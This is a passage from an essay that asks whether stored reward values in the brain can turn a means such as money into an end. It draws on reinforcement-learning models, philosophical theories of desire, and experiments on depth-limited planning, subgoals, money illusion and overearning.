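The largest gap may be that the experiments use lights and tones, whereas people care about things like generosity. Rigoli suggests that a person might learn to value going to religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents, and then infer that they value tradition. They might then pursue tradition in new situations. Rigoli calls this explanation speculative, and it requires much more than a stored value.

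### A brain that keeps no labels

Both arguments so far assume that a brain keeps its rewards and its forecasts apart. Yudkowsky himself doubts that human brains separate them cleanly. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief, although someone may hold the first only because of the second. Telling the means from the end takes effort, and people often get it wrong.

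Some AI safety researchers go further and suggest that the brain doesn't distinguish means from ends at all. In their view, when a thought comes to mind, part of the brain judges how good it is, and does so in the same way whether the thought is of something good in itself or something good for what it leads to.

For example, a person with a new phone at first takes it out only to read messages. After enough repetitions, the brain attaches some value to taking out the phone, and the person does it without knowing why. On this view, the thought of taking out the phone has come to seem good, but nothing in the brain has registered a means turning into an end.

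A bolder version is that human values in general, even abstract ones like freedom, are a critic's estimates of future reward. "Value" would then mean nearly the same thing in ethics as in reinforcement learning. The critic would evaluate plans as well as familiar situations, so these values could guide people in situations new to them.

This would explain why people find it hard to say which of their aims are ultimate, but it fits other facts less well. Many people work for decades at jobs they never come to like, although every month of work leads to pay. Most people who have never taken heroin don't want it, although their reward system would probably respond strongly if they took it. A defender could answer that the critic has learned to assign a low value to the whole prospect of taking heroin, including addiction. But then what a person values depends on what they know and can imagine,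 not only on which experiences came before reward.

The distinction between means and ends might still be useful even if the brain doesn't label aims as one or the other. A person may give up one aim on learning that it no longer leads to anything else they want, yet keep another after similar news. They have treated the two aims differently, whether or not their brain recorded a difference beforehand.

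### Desire as what drives learning

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder starts his account of desire from learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to get it. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) repeats Warren Quinn's well-known objection to this theory. Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees but takes no pleasure in it and can give no reason for it. The man is disposed to turn on radios, but he doesn't seem to want them on. He resembles a rat that presses a lever purely out of habit.

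Schroeder proposes instead that a creature desires something if it uses its representation of that thing to drive reward-based learning. He and Nomy Arpaly later developed the theory in a book, *In Praise of Desire*. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, on their account neither acting to get a thing nor taking pleasure in it is essential to desiring it. Critics find this hard to accept because it implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still desire sunny days.

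Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems not to make the rat's light an end, even though the light drives the learning of a new action. The theory ties desire to the reward a creature receives, rather than the reward it expects. Food contributes to the prediction error as reward received, whereas the light contributes only by raising the rat's expectation of reward.

The other detail is how long the light can reinforce behavior. A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that the object of an intrinsic desire, meaning a desire for something as an end, must be able to keep producing reward signals without continuing to be associated with other things. The light meets this condition on the first day after the food has made the rat ill, but fails it later, once extinction has removed its ability to reinforce behavior.

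Schroeder does allow learning to create new ends. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence often comes before both. If the baby understands that she brings them about, it will want her there as a means. Even if it doesn't understand this, reward-based learning can give it an intrinsic desire for her presence. This is close to what Gay described, with a mechanism added. But her presence counts as an end under Schroeder's condition only if it still acts as a reward after it stops predicting milk. That would require something like Rigoli's proposed conversion of expected reward into reward.

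The condition may be too strict. Because appetite comes and goes, Schroeder classes even the desire for food as instrumental, serving an unconscious desire to keep the body's levels of sugar, salt and so on near their set points. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a hungry child reaching for a bread roll surely wants something besides steady blood sugar for its own sake. If food is only a means, a light that predicts food is unlikely to be an end, but "end" has then lost much of its ordinary meaning.

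Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to the wrong part of the reward system. In one of his examples, a man remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child and buys one. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it is much too sweet. If desire depends on the reward received, he had not really wanted the bar. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that he wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. Pober finds it more natural to say that he wanted the bar, so he identifies desire with what the reward system expects to be rewarding. Timing also favours this view, since a desire must come before the action it causes, and the reward comes afterwards.

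Arpaly and Schroeder considered whether stored values could be desires and rejected the idea because predictions are true or false, whereas desires are neither. The argument that a stored value is only a forecast has the same basis. Pober answers that it matters what a creature does with the prediction. Someone who believes that tomorrow will be sunny should give up the belief if it rains, whereas someone who wants sun should bring it about if they can, for instance with a weather machine. So a stored value can still be a desire even if it is a forecast.

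It still isn't clear that the rat desires the light. In Pober's theory, a cue that predicts food belongs to the desire for food, and the brain must contain a real link between the two. A cached value contains no such link. It would also be odd to say that a rat desires food when it refuses to eat it. Pober accepts that a cue can become an object of intrinsic desire, but that is a further change, which the cue's ability to predict reward doesn't guarantee.

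### Three tests for an end

These disagreements are partly about which test to use. Schroeder's test is whether a thing trains new behaviour. Yudkowsky and Rigoli are more concerned with whether the desire survives when the thing loses its purpose. Yudkowsky would call a surviving desire a mistake, while Rigoli would call it a new end. Philosophers have also asked whether a person endorses the desire on reflection, and this may matter most in the case of a miser.

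The tests give different results for money and for the cues in the rat experiments:

| Thing wanted | Does it train new behaviour? | Does the desire survive loss of purpose? | Does the person endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light, after its food has made the rat ill | Yes | At first | Does not apply |
| A cue linked only to a flavour, after the same illness | Only before the illness | No | Does not apply |
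| A banknote, after the government has cancelled it | Only before the cancellation | Usually not | Usually not |
| Money that a contented miser will never spend | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Money that a miser hoards but wishes he didn't | Probably | Yes | No |

The easiest test to pass is whether a thing can train new behaviour. Someone who finds a banknote on an unfamiliar path may well look there again, though they want the note only for what it buys. Similarly, the healthy rats worked for a flavour cue only until the food became sickening. Passing this test shows that a thing can act as a reinforcer, which nearly every useful means can do.

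Survival is a more demanding test, but researchers interpret it in opposite ways. Abel and Ho describe a rat that has learned where to find water in a maze. The experimenters then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that water was its goal, and if it keeps going there, they attribute this to habit. Rigoli instead treats persistence in seeking the light as evidence that the light is an end.

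The two readings are compatible if we look at what persists. The rat in the maze repeats an old route, whereas Parkinson's rats learned a new action because it produced the light. They were flexible about how to get the light, and the loss of what it had once led to did not stop them, as we would expect if the light were an end. This is the best behavioural argument for Rigoli's view.

The timing of the test matters because a stored value alone makes an agent treat something like an end only until experience corrects that value. If the desire persisted through that experience, something else would have to explain it, such as a change in the reward function.

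The test of endorsement can't apply to rats. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that having desires about one's own desires is what makes someone a person, and a rat presumably has none. But a hungry rat seems to want food as directly as anyone does, so it would be strange to conclude that rats have no ends. Endorsement therefore can't be part of what an end is in general. For people, it helps to settle whether they are content to have a particular end.

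Even then, a person may approve of a desire for an ulterior purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone woken by a drunk in the street, who wants to yell but also wants not to act on that desire, perhaps simply for fear of rocks through the window. A miser might likewise approve of his love of money because it keeps him out of debt, which would be endorsing it as a means. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a stricter standard, on which satisfying a desire makes a person's life go better only if the desire would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for confronting one's desires with the relevant facts.

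In addiction, the endorsement test can give a very different result from the other tests. According to Pober, addictive drugs make the reward system consistently predict more reward than the drugs will bring. Arpaly and Schroeder don't count the extra pull this creates as desire, so they argue that addicts deserve less blame for acting on it. In Pober's theory the extra pull is part of the desire, so that excuse fails, though there may be others. Either way, an addict may find new ways to pursue the drug while wishing to be free of it.

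Two misers could have the same stored value for money and both know they will never spend it. One enjoys the hoard and would refuse a cure for miserliness, while the other would gladly take one. A scientist who measured only the stored values could not tell them apart, but Mill's description of money as part of a person's happiness fits only the first.

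## Can someone who plans ahead still treat a means as an end?

People who love money often make elaborate plans to get it, such as comparing tax rules, negotiating contracts and moving to cities where the pay is better. A stored value may explain why the rats in Parkinson's experiment pressed a lever for a light, but it seems a poor explanation of why a miser hoards money. Someone who can plan ten years of investments can presumably also work out that they will never spend the proceeds.

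This objection assumes that a planner follows each plan through to its last consequence. Nobody can do this in real life, because the number of possible sequences grows too fast. The planner has to stop somewhere and estimate how good the situation is at that point, and a stored value can provide that estimate.

### Where the plan stops

Suppose a planner looks k steps ahead. The worth of a plan is then

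R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏ × V(Sₖ)

The R terms are the rewards the planner expects along the way. Sₖ is the state where it stops looking ahead, and V(Sₖ) is the stored value of that state. If k is 0, the planner relies only on a stored value, and the choice is purely model-free. If the plan reaches the end of the chain, there are no later rewards to estimate, and the choice is purely model-based.

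In the earlier example, the stored values are 8.1 for the bus, 9 for work and 10 for money, and γ is 0.9. The learner now hears that the food has become worthless, but has not yet bought any.

| Steps ahead | Where the plan stops | Worth of catching the bus before the news | Worth after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bus | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 1 | Work | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 2 | Money | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | 8.1 |
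| 3 | Food | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | 0.81 × 0 = 0 |

Before the news, the depth of planning makes no difference because the stored values are correct. After the news, a planner who stops at money still values money at 10, while one who looks a step further values it at 0.

The planner who stops at money can adapt to new options instead of just repeating an old routine. If a friend offers a new job that pays after one step instead of two, the new plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the planner takes the job. The planner knows the food is worthless, but their plans end at the money, so that knowledge doesn't affect the choice.

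The formula also complicates the maze experiment that could test Rigoli's proposal. A rat that looked one step ahead and then used a stored value would turn left towards the light, even if the light was not part of its reward function. To distinguish this rat from one whose reward function did include the light, an experimenter would also have to check whether the preference survived extinction.

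### Counting pieces in chess

Chess players routinely plan this way. Only the result counts, but players can rarely calculate as far as checkmate, so they look a few moves ahead and judge the position they reach, largely by counting pieces. Beginners learn that a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. The side with more points usually wins, although the points are not in the rules and do not themselves decide the result.

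Suppose a chess player can capture the opponent's queen, but the opponent can then give checkmate. A player who looks only one move ahead and counts pieces will take the queen, while one who also considers the reply will not. Strong players will give up their own queen to force checkmate, so for them the queen is still a means.

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Its neural network gives each position a number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). To choose a move, the program explores possible continuations and uses this number to judge those it stops exploring before the game ends. The network learns from the final results of games rather than from the estimate for the next position, as in temporal-difference learning, but its number doesn't record why a position is good.

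Suppose someone changed the rules so that whoever gives checkmate loses, but did not retrain the network. The program would apply the new rule to any checkmate its search found, and judge all other positions by the values learned under the old rules. It would probably plan skillfully to trap the enemy king, then avoid giving checkmate.

### Do people plan like this?

In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (2016), Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues tested 30 London students on a three-stage game. The students first chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its usual middle state 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other picture's. A second choice then led, with the same odds, to one of four final states. Only one of these held a point, which moved about every five rounds. Half the students had two seconds for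 each response, and half had 0.7 seconds.

A player's next choice after winning a point can show how far ahead they plan. Suppose the first step led to its usual middle state, but the second step led to an unusual final state. That winning final state is easier to reach through the other middle state, so someone who plans both steps changes their first choice. Someone who plans only one step and then relies on stored values credits the middle state they passed through, so they repeat their first choice.

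| Steps on the winning round | Full planning | One step, then stored values | Stored values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, unusual | Change | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual, usual | Change | Change | Repeat |
| Unusual, unusual | Repeat | Change | Repeat |

Both groups showed clear signs of full planning. The hurried students also showed clear signs of a mixed strategy, in which they planned one step and then used stored values. In the other group, the signs of this strategy were clear after losses (rounds without a point) but uncertain after wins (p = 0.073). Time pressure weakened full planning. It also strengthened the mixed strategy after wins, but not after losses. For the first choice, the best statistical model of each group combined full planning with the mixed strategy and left out pure habit.

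Planning only one step ahead can't by itself explain the students' choices. The first stage never gives a point, so a planner who stopped there without a stored value would have had no reason to prefer either picture.

These results are good evidence that people use stored values when they plan, though each group had only 15 students. The points counted towards a payment of between £7 and £30, so they never lost their worth. This means the experiment doesn't show that people keep planning to get something after it has become useless.

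### Why not look one step further?

In the example, money is only one step from food. Someone who can plan a career could easily reason through that step, and a miser has forty years to do so.

Someone who can plan may still see little reason to take the time. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, treat the depth of planning as something a planner can optimise. Kool and colleagues describe related models in which the brain plans only when it is uncertain enough about its stored values to make planning worth the time. On these models, people have least reason to check the value of the means that have been most reliable. If money has always bought things, for example, its value seems certain.

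However, people plan more when more is at stake. In an experiment, Kool and colleagues multiplied the rewards in a game by five on some rounds. Players relied more on planning in those rounds, but only in a version of the game where planning earned them more. So a decision about a large fortune should prompt more thought than one about a coin, if the owner expects thinking to help.

Thinking can also change the stored value itself. In an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto that Kool and colleagues describe, people first learned where options A and B led, and then that A brought more reward. Next, without choosing between A and B again, they learned that the state B led to was the better one. When they returned to the original choice, their preference shifted towards B.

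A simple temporal-difference learner would not have shifted, because it never went through the whole sequence again. A pure planner would not have shifted either, because the experimenters had said that only the first choice now counted. Kool and colleagues suggest that people had mentally replayed the sequence and updated their stored values as if they had lived through it. The shift was weaker when people did a demanding memory task while learning about the later states, and stronger when they had a short rest before the final test.

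If imagined events can correct stored values, a miser can lose interest in money without going shopping. Limited planning is therefore a better explanation for an attachment that someone never examines than for one that survives years of reflection.

### Choosing goals by habit

Stored values may also affect which goal a person plans for. Cushman and Morris's *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015) proposes that people select goals by habit and then plan how to achieve them.

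Kool and colleagues illustrate this with a journalist who covers a different story each day. Getting interviews is a good goal every day, so the journalist can choose it by its stored value. But interviewing a president and interviewing a dissident take quite different steps, which the journalist has to plan.

In one of Cushman and Morris's experiments, players chose between two options drawn from a set of four. Options 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and the others to a red one. Every option had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead, so a reward after green gave a planner no reason to prefer any of them. A simple habit would have strengthened only the option just chosen. Yet when players chose option 1, landed on green and got a reward, they later chose option 3 more often. The reward had apparently strengthened the goal of reaching blue, even though they had not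 reached it.

A goal can therefore gain value from a reward that pursuing it did not cause. Someone who happened to be pursuing money during a happy period of life might come to value the pursuit highly because of that happiness, and then plan carefully for it.

Keramati and colleagues point out that this model can't explain their results. If winning a point only strengthened the goal a player had been aiming for, the player would choose the same picture again regardless of which steps had led to the point. People may use different methods in different tasks, and Kool and colleagues say it is unclear whether people use both at once.

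*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) hypothesises that the brain values things differently when choosing a goal than when pursuing it. Someone whose goal is to earn money might then judge each step by how much it brings in, and ask what the money is for only when choosing a new goal.

*Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the effects of reward on a goal outlast the reward. Eighty-six people judged displays of moving shapes by colour, shape or direction, with a cue on each trial showing which rule to use. Under one rule, correct answers had an 85 per cent chance of a reward, compared with 15 per cent under the other two. After a break, people continued the task knowing there would be no more rewards. They were still slightly faster and more accurate under the rule that had been rewarded most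 often.

The old rule did not clearly interfere with the others once the rewards had stopped. The cue also determined which rule people followed, so although they had become better at pursuing one goal, they could not show whether they wanted it more.

### Subgoals and temporary rewards

A planner can make a long task easier by dividing it into subgoals. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, the learner gets a temporary reward for reaching each one. Botvinick, Niv and Barto suggested in 2009 that the brain might do the same.

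Suppose the learner adopts "get paid" as a subgoal, with a temporary reward of 1, and keeps a separate set of values for pursuing it. The first time the learner is paid, the prediction error in this set is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. This makes the learner more likely to finish the shift the next time it pursues the subgoal, even if it never buys food. In the main set of values, being paid still brings a reward of 0. If the food becomes worthless, the learner eventually stops adopting the subgoal, while a planner can drop it at once. The learner still knows how to earn money, but getting paid no longer brings the temporary reward.

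Brain recordings provide some support for this. In a 2011 study by Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues, people steered a truck to collect a package and deliver it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped further from the truck, but the whole journey stayed the same length. The participants' brains still responded as if something had gone worse than expected. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* counts this among the evidence that the brain computes prediction errors for subgoals as well as for final goals.

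Almost anything can serve as a goal of this kind. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle and colleagues had people learn from abstract images they had never seen. Images that matched the current goal could take the place of rewards and produced reward-like signals in brain circuits that use dopamine.

A reward-like signal is not enough to make something an end. If it were, these experimenters would have created a new end each time they told people which image to aim for. The participants presumably didn't want to collect such images at home. They treated an image as good because it counted as success in the task. A temporary reward depends on a further decision about whether the subgoal is worth having. If a person drops a subgoal when its purpose no longer applies, the subgoal is still a means, however rewarding it was to reach.

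This difference is easy to miss in brain scans. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) asked people to pick sometimes the best option and sometimes the worst. Their choices and much of their brain activity depended more on how well an option fitted the current instruction than on how rewarding it was. In an ordinary experiment, people always look for the best option, so the effects of fit and reward would look the same.

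People sometimes keep pursuing a goal after it no longer applies. In the task used in *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, one symbol had value only when the goal was to gain a reward, and another was harmful only when the goal was to avoid punishment. People tended to persist with the avoidance goal. Gershman (2025) notes in *Subjective functions* that such persistence is common and can be useful when many goals compete for attention.

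Gershman also suggests why most goals nevertheless lose their appeal. In the simplest version of his theory, a goal's appeal is the value a person can get by pursuing it minus the value they already expect. Once they know exactly how to reach the end of a maze and what getting there is worth, the difference is zero, and they look for something else to do. This resembles Allport's idea that only unfinished things motivate people.

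A goal might last longer if the brain no longer had to set it deliberately. In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) had people learn which key to press for each of six pictures. The feedback was either points or images that the experimenters had labelled as goals. The 54 participants learned less well from goal images than from points, even with only one goal image to recognise, and worse still as the number rose to four. In a second experiment, with the number of goal images held constant, 51 people learned better when one feature, such as colour, identified them all.

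Molinaro and Collins think people at first hold a goal in working memory, which leaves less room for learning. With practice, people reduce the goal to a simple rule, store the rule in long-term memory and apply it automatically. A chess beginner might start with a particular winning position in mind, then learn to control the centre of the board, and eventually do so without thinking.

A rule like this is closer to an end than an ordinary subgoal is, because it could in principle keep producing rewards after the person had forgotten why they adopted it. But the participants were still pursuing the goals the experimenters had given them. In a stronger test, experimenters would have people practice with a goal for weeks, tell them it no longer counted, and then check whether they would learn a new action just to reach it.

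## How much of the desire for money does this explain?

Most people learn to pursue money in everyday life, without weeks of laboratory practice. Someone who has bought something every day for forty years has exchanged money for something they wanted on more than 14,000 occasions. If stored values can make any means attractive in itself, money should be one of the most likely examples.

If this mechanism contributes to the desire for money, getting money should strengthen whatever people did to get it, as food does. People should still want money to some degree when it can buy nothing they want, and they should want it more if it has come before many kinds of reward, or before rewards in many places. The evidence for these predictions is uneven, and some of them would also hold for people who simply plan well.

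### Money in the brain scanner

People tend to repeat actions that have earned them money, and their brains respond to money much as they respond to food. *Processing of primary and secondary rewards* (Sescousse et al., 2013) combined 87 imaging studies in which a total of 1,452 participants received money, food or erotic pictures. All three rewards engaged a common network, including the ventral striatum, which receives dopamine, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. But money produced a distinct response at the very front of the orbitofrontal cortex, and food and erotic pictures engaged the anterior insula more strongly than money did.

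This overlap should appear even if money is only a means, so it doesn't show that money is an end. Unexpected money produces a prediction error even if all its value comes from what it buys. A planner would also have reason to be pleased, since money won during a brain scan can buy things later.

Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, draw a stronger conclusion from an experiment in which people could get tokens for an online bookshop. Offers of immediate tokens activated brain areas associated with immediate reward, although any book was days away. Lea and Webley argue that if people cared only about what money buys, their brains should have treated the tokens as a delayed reward. But the temporal-difference rule predicts that the brain will respond at once to a means that signals a later reward. The dopamine neurons of Schultz's monkeys, for example, fired at a light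 that signalled juice.

Two rewards can also engage the same brain area in different ways. *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* reports that naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors, reduced the ventral striatum's response to erotic pictures but had no significant effect on its response to winning money. Perhaps people enjoyed the pictures immediately, while the money could only bring them something later. The missing effect for money is only weak evidence of a difference, but it is a reason not to infer that two rewards give the same kind of pleasure because they activate the same area.

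In *Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward*, 28 volunteers discounted delayed food more steeply than delayed money. Choices about money also involved more activity than choices about food in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with deliberate control. These results fit the idea that people value money as a tool they can keep and plan with, but they don't rule out that money also has a cached value.

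### Money that buys nothing

Money has so many uses that it is hard to test what happens when it loses its purpose. According to the review *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants*, making a reward less appealing reduces people's motivation for foods such as chocolate milk, but not for money. A planner would also stay motivated by money, since someone who is sick of chocolate milk can buy something else. To repeat Parkinson's rat experiment with money, an experimenter would have to make everything that money can buy unappealing.

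The collapse of a currency comes closer. Lea and Webley report that people lose interest in the currency very quickly. A simple temporal-difference learner would lose interest more slowly, because it would have to try to spend the notes and fail. In countries with long periods of high inflation, people have lost interest in the local money but still wanted dollars, as a planner also would.

Lea and Webley add that the loss of interest is rarely total, and mention anecdotes of people clinging to worthless foreign or devalued money. This behavior might reflect a stored value, but keeping an old banknote in a drawer takes no effort. People working to get more of this money would be stronger evidence.

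*Money illusion*, the tendency to judge money by its face value rather than by what it buys, looks like a better candidate for this explanation. Suppose a ten-pound note has a stored value of 10, and prices then double, so the note is worth only 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, its stored value would still be about 7.4 after seven purchases and 5.6 after twenty. Under steady inflation, the stored value would always be a little too high.

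But money illusion also affects people who are not spending the money. Lea and Webley cite evidence that it helped to erode child support payments in the United States, because judges, lawyers and parents thought in nominal amounts. A judge who forgets to allow for inflation probably doesn't do so out of attachment to money. One explanation they discuss is that people struggle to keep both the nominal and the real amount in mind.

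### More uses and more places

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought money should be more attractive than an ordinary conditioned reinforcer because it is paired with many rewards, including food, drink and warmth. He called such things *generalized reinforcers*. He expected these pairings to make a reinforcer stronger and also stop it from depending on any particular need. For example, a person who has just eaten still wants money.

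Under the temporal-difference rule, being able to buy different things raises a token's stored value when needs change. Suppose someone is hungry half the time and thirsty the other half, and food and drink are each worth 10 when needed and 0 otherwise. A token that buys only food is then worth 5 on average, while a token that buys either is always worth 10. If food and drink were each always worth 10, the two tokens would have the same stored value, so the rule doesn't predict a bonus for variety itself.

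A planner would prefer the more useful token for the same reason. Skinner's idea therefore supports the cached-value account only if generalized reinforcers keep their strength after *all* the rewards associated with them have lost their appeal, or are stronger than their usefulness warrants. Rigoli judges that experiments have given Skinner's hypothesis "at best modest support".

Rigoli proposes instead that the number of settings matters, so money should be more valuable to someone who has used it in the markets of several towns than to someone who has used it in only one. The brain might infer from varied experience that money is good everywhere, and then seek it without checking the circumstances, which would save a great deal of planning. Varied experience might also protect the stored value, because animals that stop responding in one place often start again in another. Similarly, someone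 whose money is refused at one shop may stop offering it there without valuing money much less.

Nobody has tested this systematically. Experimenters could let two groups exchange tokens for snacks equally often, one group always in the same room and the other in five different rooms. They could then make the snacks unappealing and see which group worked harder for tokens in a new room. Rigoli's hypothesis predicts that the second group would work harder.

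Extra uses can even make money seem worth less. Spiller and Ariely (2020), in *How does the perceived value of a medium of exchange depend on…*, asked people what they would pay for things like gift cards. In two experiments with 2,205 participants in total, people valued a card with more uses less than a card with fewer when the added uses were much less attractive. But a card that works in two shops can't be worth less than a card for the better shop alone, since its owner can ignore the other shop.

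Spiller and Ariely think people judge the card by averaging the values of its uses. If the best use is worth $10 and the other $6, the card seems to be worth $8. If the other use is worth $2, the card seems to be worth $6. A cached value wouldn't produce this result, because someone who always spent the card on the $10 item would store a value close to $10, whatever else the card could buy. The averaging also seemed to disappear when people stated their preferences among the uses beforehand, so it probably arises when people judge the card rather than from years of spending.

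These were judgements about gift cards, and cash may be different because people have used it for so long. But the experiments do show that people don't automatically prefer more versatile money.

### Earning more than one can use

The psychologist Christopher Hsee has studied what people do when they earn something they can't fully use. He began with what *Medium Maximization* (Hsee, Yu and colleagues, 2003) calls a *medium*, a token that people receive for their effort and can trade for what they want, but has no value in itself.

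AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes an experiment in which students could work for six minutes and get a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or for seven minutes and get a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. For another group, the shorter task paid 60 points and the longer one 100; 50 to 99 points bought vanilla, and 100 bought pistachio. The work and the ice cream were the same as before, but more than half of this group chose the longer task.

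These students behaved like planners who stop one step too soon. 100 points is more than 60, and the choice looks different only if one goes on to compare the ice creams. But the students had never used these points before, so they could not have learned a stored value for them from spending them. At most, they carried over a general lesson from money, exam marks and games that a higher number is better.

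Later experiments in *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people work for more than they need when they have no good reason to. The science blog MindBlog (2013) quotes the procedure, which had two phases of five minutes each. In the first, people could listen to pleasant piano music or press a key to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood. They earned a chocolate each time they had heard enough noises. In the second phase they could eat the chocolates, but they knew from the start that they could not take any away, so any they left uneaten were useless to them.

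Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that people who had to hear 20 noises to earn each chocolate earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. People who had to hear 120 noises per chocolate earned an average of 2.5. When a separate group was asked how many chocolates would satisfy them, four was the most common answer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*.

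The group with the higher earning rate therefore listened to at least 214 noises on average, although 86 would have been enough to earn everything they ate. The other group listened to at least 300. The earning rates differed sixfold, but the amount of work differed much less. Hsee and colleagues call this *mindless accumulation*: people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough.

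They then tried two ways of interrupting it. In one experiment, people earned jokes that would all appear on a screen within three minutes, so earning too many left too little time to read each one. Half the participants first had to say how many they wanted. In another, each chocolate took only 10 noises to earn, and some people learned when they reached 12 chocolates that they could earn no more. Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn’t spend so much time working*, a summary of the paper, gives the approximate amounts for that experiment.

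| Group | Average earned | Average eaten, or ideal number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 noises per chocolate | 10.7 | 4.3 eaten |
| 120 noises per chocolate | 2.5 | About 4 ideal |
| Jokes, no question beforehand | 11.3 | 6.6 ideal |
| Jokes, after saying how many they wanted | 6.9 | 6.6 ideal |
| 10 noises per chocolate, no limit | About 15 | About 7 eaten |
| 10 noises per chocolate, with a limit | About 9 | About 7 eaten |

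People who faced a limit could have kept listening to the noise, but they listened less and felt happier, so those without a limit probably weren't pressing the key because they enjoyed it. They also weren't earning chocolates to save for later or give to a friend, because they weren't allowed to keep leftovers.

A long history of caching can't fully explain this behaviour. The participants already liked chocolate, but they had no experience of earning it with sawing noises, and few people have ever stockpiled jokes. Old lessons about earning may have carried over to the new task. But a simple question brought the number of jokes close to the ideal, which suggests that people hadn't thought about how many they wanted. If they had wanted a large pile of jokes for its own sake, the question should have made little difference.

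Misers may be different, because they have often thought about their money and still want more. Hsee and his colleagues speculate that overearning is left over from times when people accumulated things to survive and hardly anyone could accumulate too much. If so, the tendency to accumulate would come before any stored value for money, and money would be the easiest thing to accumulate.

### A tool or a drug?

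Lea and Webley sort explanations of the desire for money into two kinds. If money is a *tool*, people want it only because they can exchange it for other things. If it is a *drug*, it acts on a natural motive without serving that motive's purpose, much as saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy. They think money is both, and suggest that it exploits instincts for trading and for playing with small objects.

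Lea and Webley class Skinner's theory as a drug theory, because in his account the attraction comes from mere association. They concede that a cognitive psychologist would see the same tokens as a means to an end, and so as a tool. Cached value is similarly hard to classify. As long as money buys things, its cached value is a useful forecast, and money is a tool. If money stops buying things, the cached value remains until experience corrects it, and in the meantime money acts like a drug.

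*Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors (2006)*, a reply to Lea and Webley, objects that their distinction between tools and drugs isn't sharp enough to say much about money, and that it gives equivocal results even for sex, food and real drugs. This criticism of the categories seems fair, but Lea and Webley's examples are still useful because many of them don't fit the idea that money is purely a tool.

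Young adults in Britain, for example, felt that it was wrong to give their mothers money, and people often find a book token more acceptable than cash, even though cash lets the recipient buy exactly what they want. Caching doesn't explain this either, because a high stored value for money should make a gift of cash more welcome. Lea and Webley's explanation is that cash makes a gift look like a trade, and families don't treat each other as trading partners. So evidence that money is more than a tool isn't necessarily evidence for cached value.

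### Safety, status and keeping score

Most people who go on earning after they have enough can give ordinary reasons for it. The most obvious is precaution, since someone with no plans to spend may still fear illness, unemployment or a long old age. A guaranteed income for life would help to distinguish precaution from cached value. A cautious saver who trusted the guarantee should feel less need for money soon after hearing of it, whereas a purely model-free learner would go on wanting money as before.

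The two explanations can also combine. Rigoli describes experiments in which animals preferred options that produced a signal that no shock was coming, though nobody has shown that the animals wanted the signal for itself. For someone who grew up poor, money may have been a similar signal, because the landlord didn't call when there was money in the house. Such a person might feel uneasy without savings even after accepting that nothing bad could happen. Money would then have a cached value based on relief rather than on pleasant purchases.

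Other people want money for the standing it gives them. Lea and Webley treat this as an extended use of money as a tool, since it still gets its owner the regard of others. If status is the motive, people should be much less interested in doubling their fortune if nobody could ever find out, or if their neighbours' fortunes would all double too. Neither condition changes what money has been paired with in the past, so a cached value should persist in both cases.

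Money can also serve as a score. Surveys of attitudes to money find that some people see it as a sign of achievement, and a businessman may want another million for roughly the same reason that a runner wants a faster time. If so, he should care how he gets the money. An inherited million pounds buys as much as a million in profit and should have about the same cached value, but it isn't evidence of his ability. The score explanation would also gain support if he lost interest in money once he had some other respected measure of success.

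A score can also be an end, but it is a different end from money. A businessman may want to win without especially wanting the pounds, just as a runner who wants a fast time doesn't want the seconds themselves. So people like Mill's lover of money, who wants the money itself, are harder to find than one might expect from how many rich people keep working.

The best candidate for this explanation would be a person who has a secure income, hides their savings from everyone, is as pleased by an inheritance as by a wage, and still works to get more. Even for this person, the value of money that is never spent should slowly fade, so a lifelong attachment would need either a very patient learner or some other reward that maintains the value.

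## What happens when a stored value is used as a reward?

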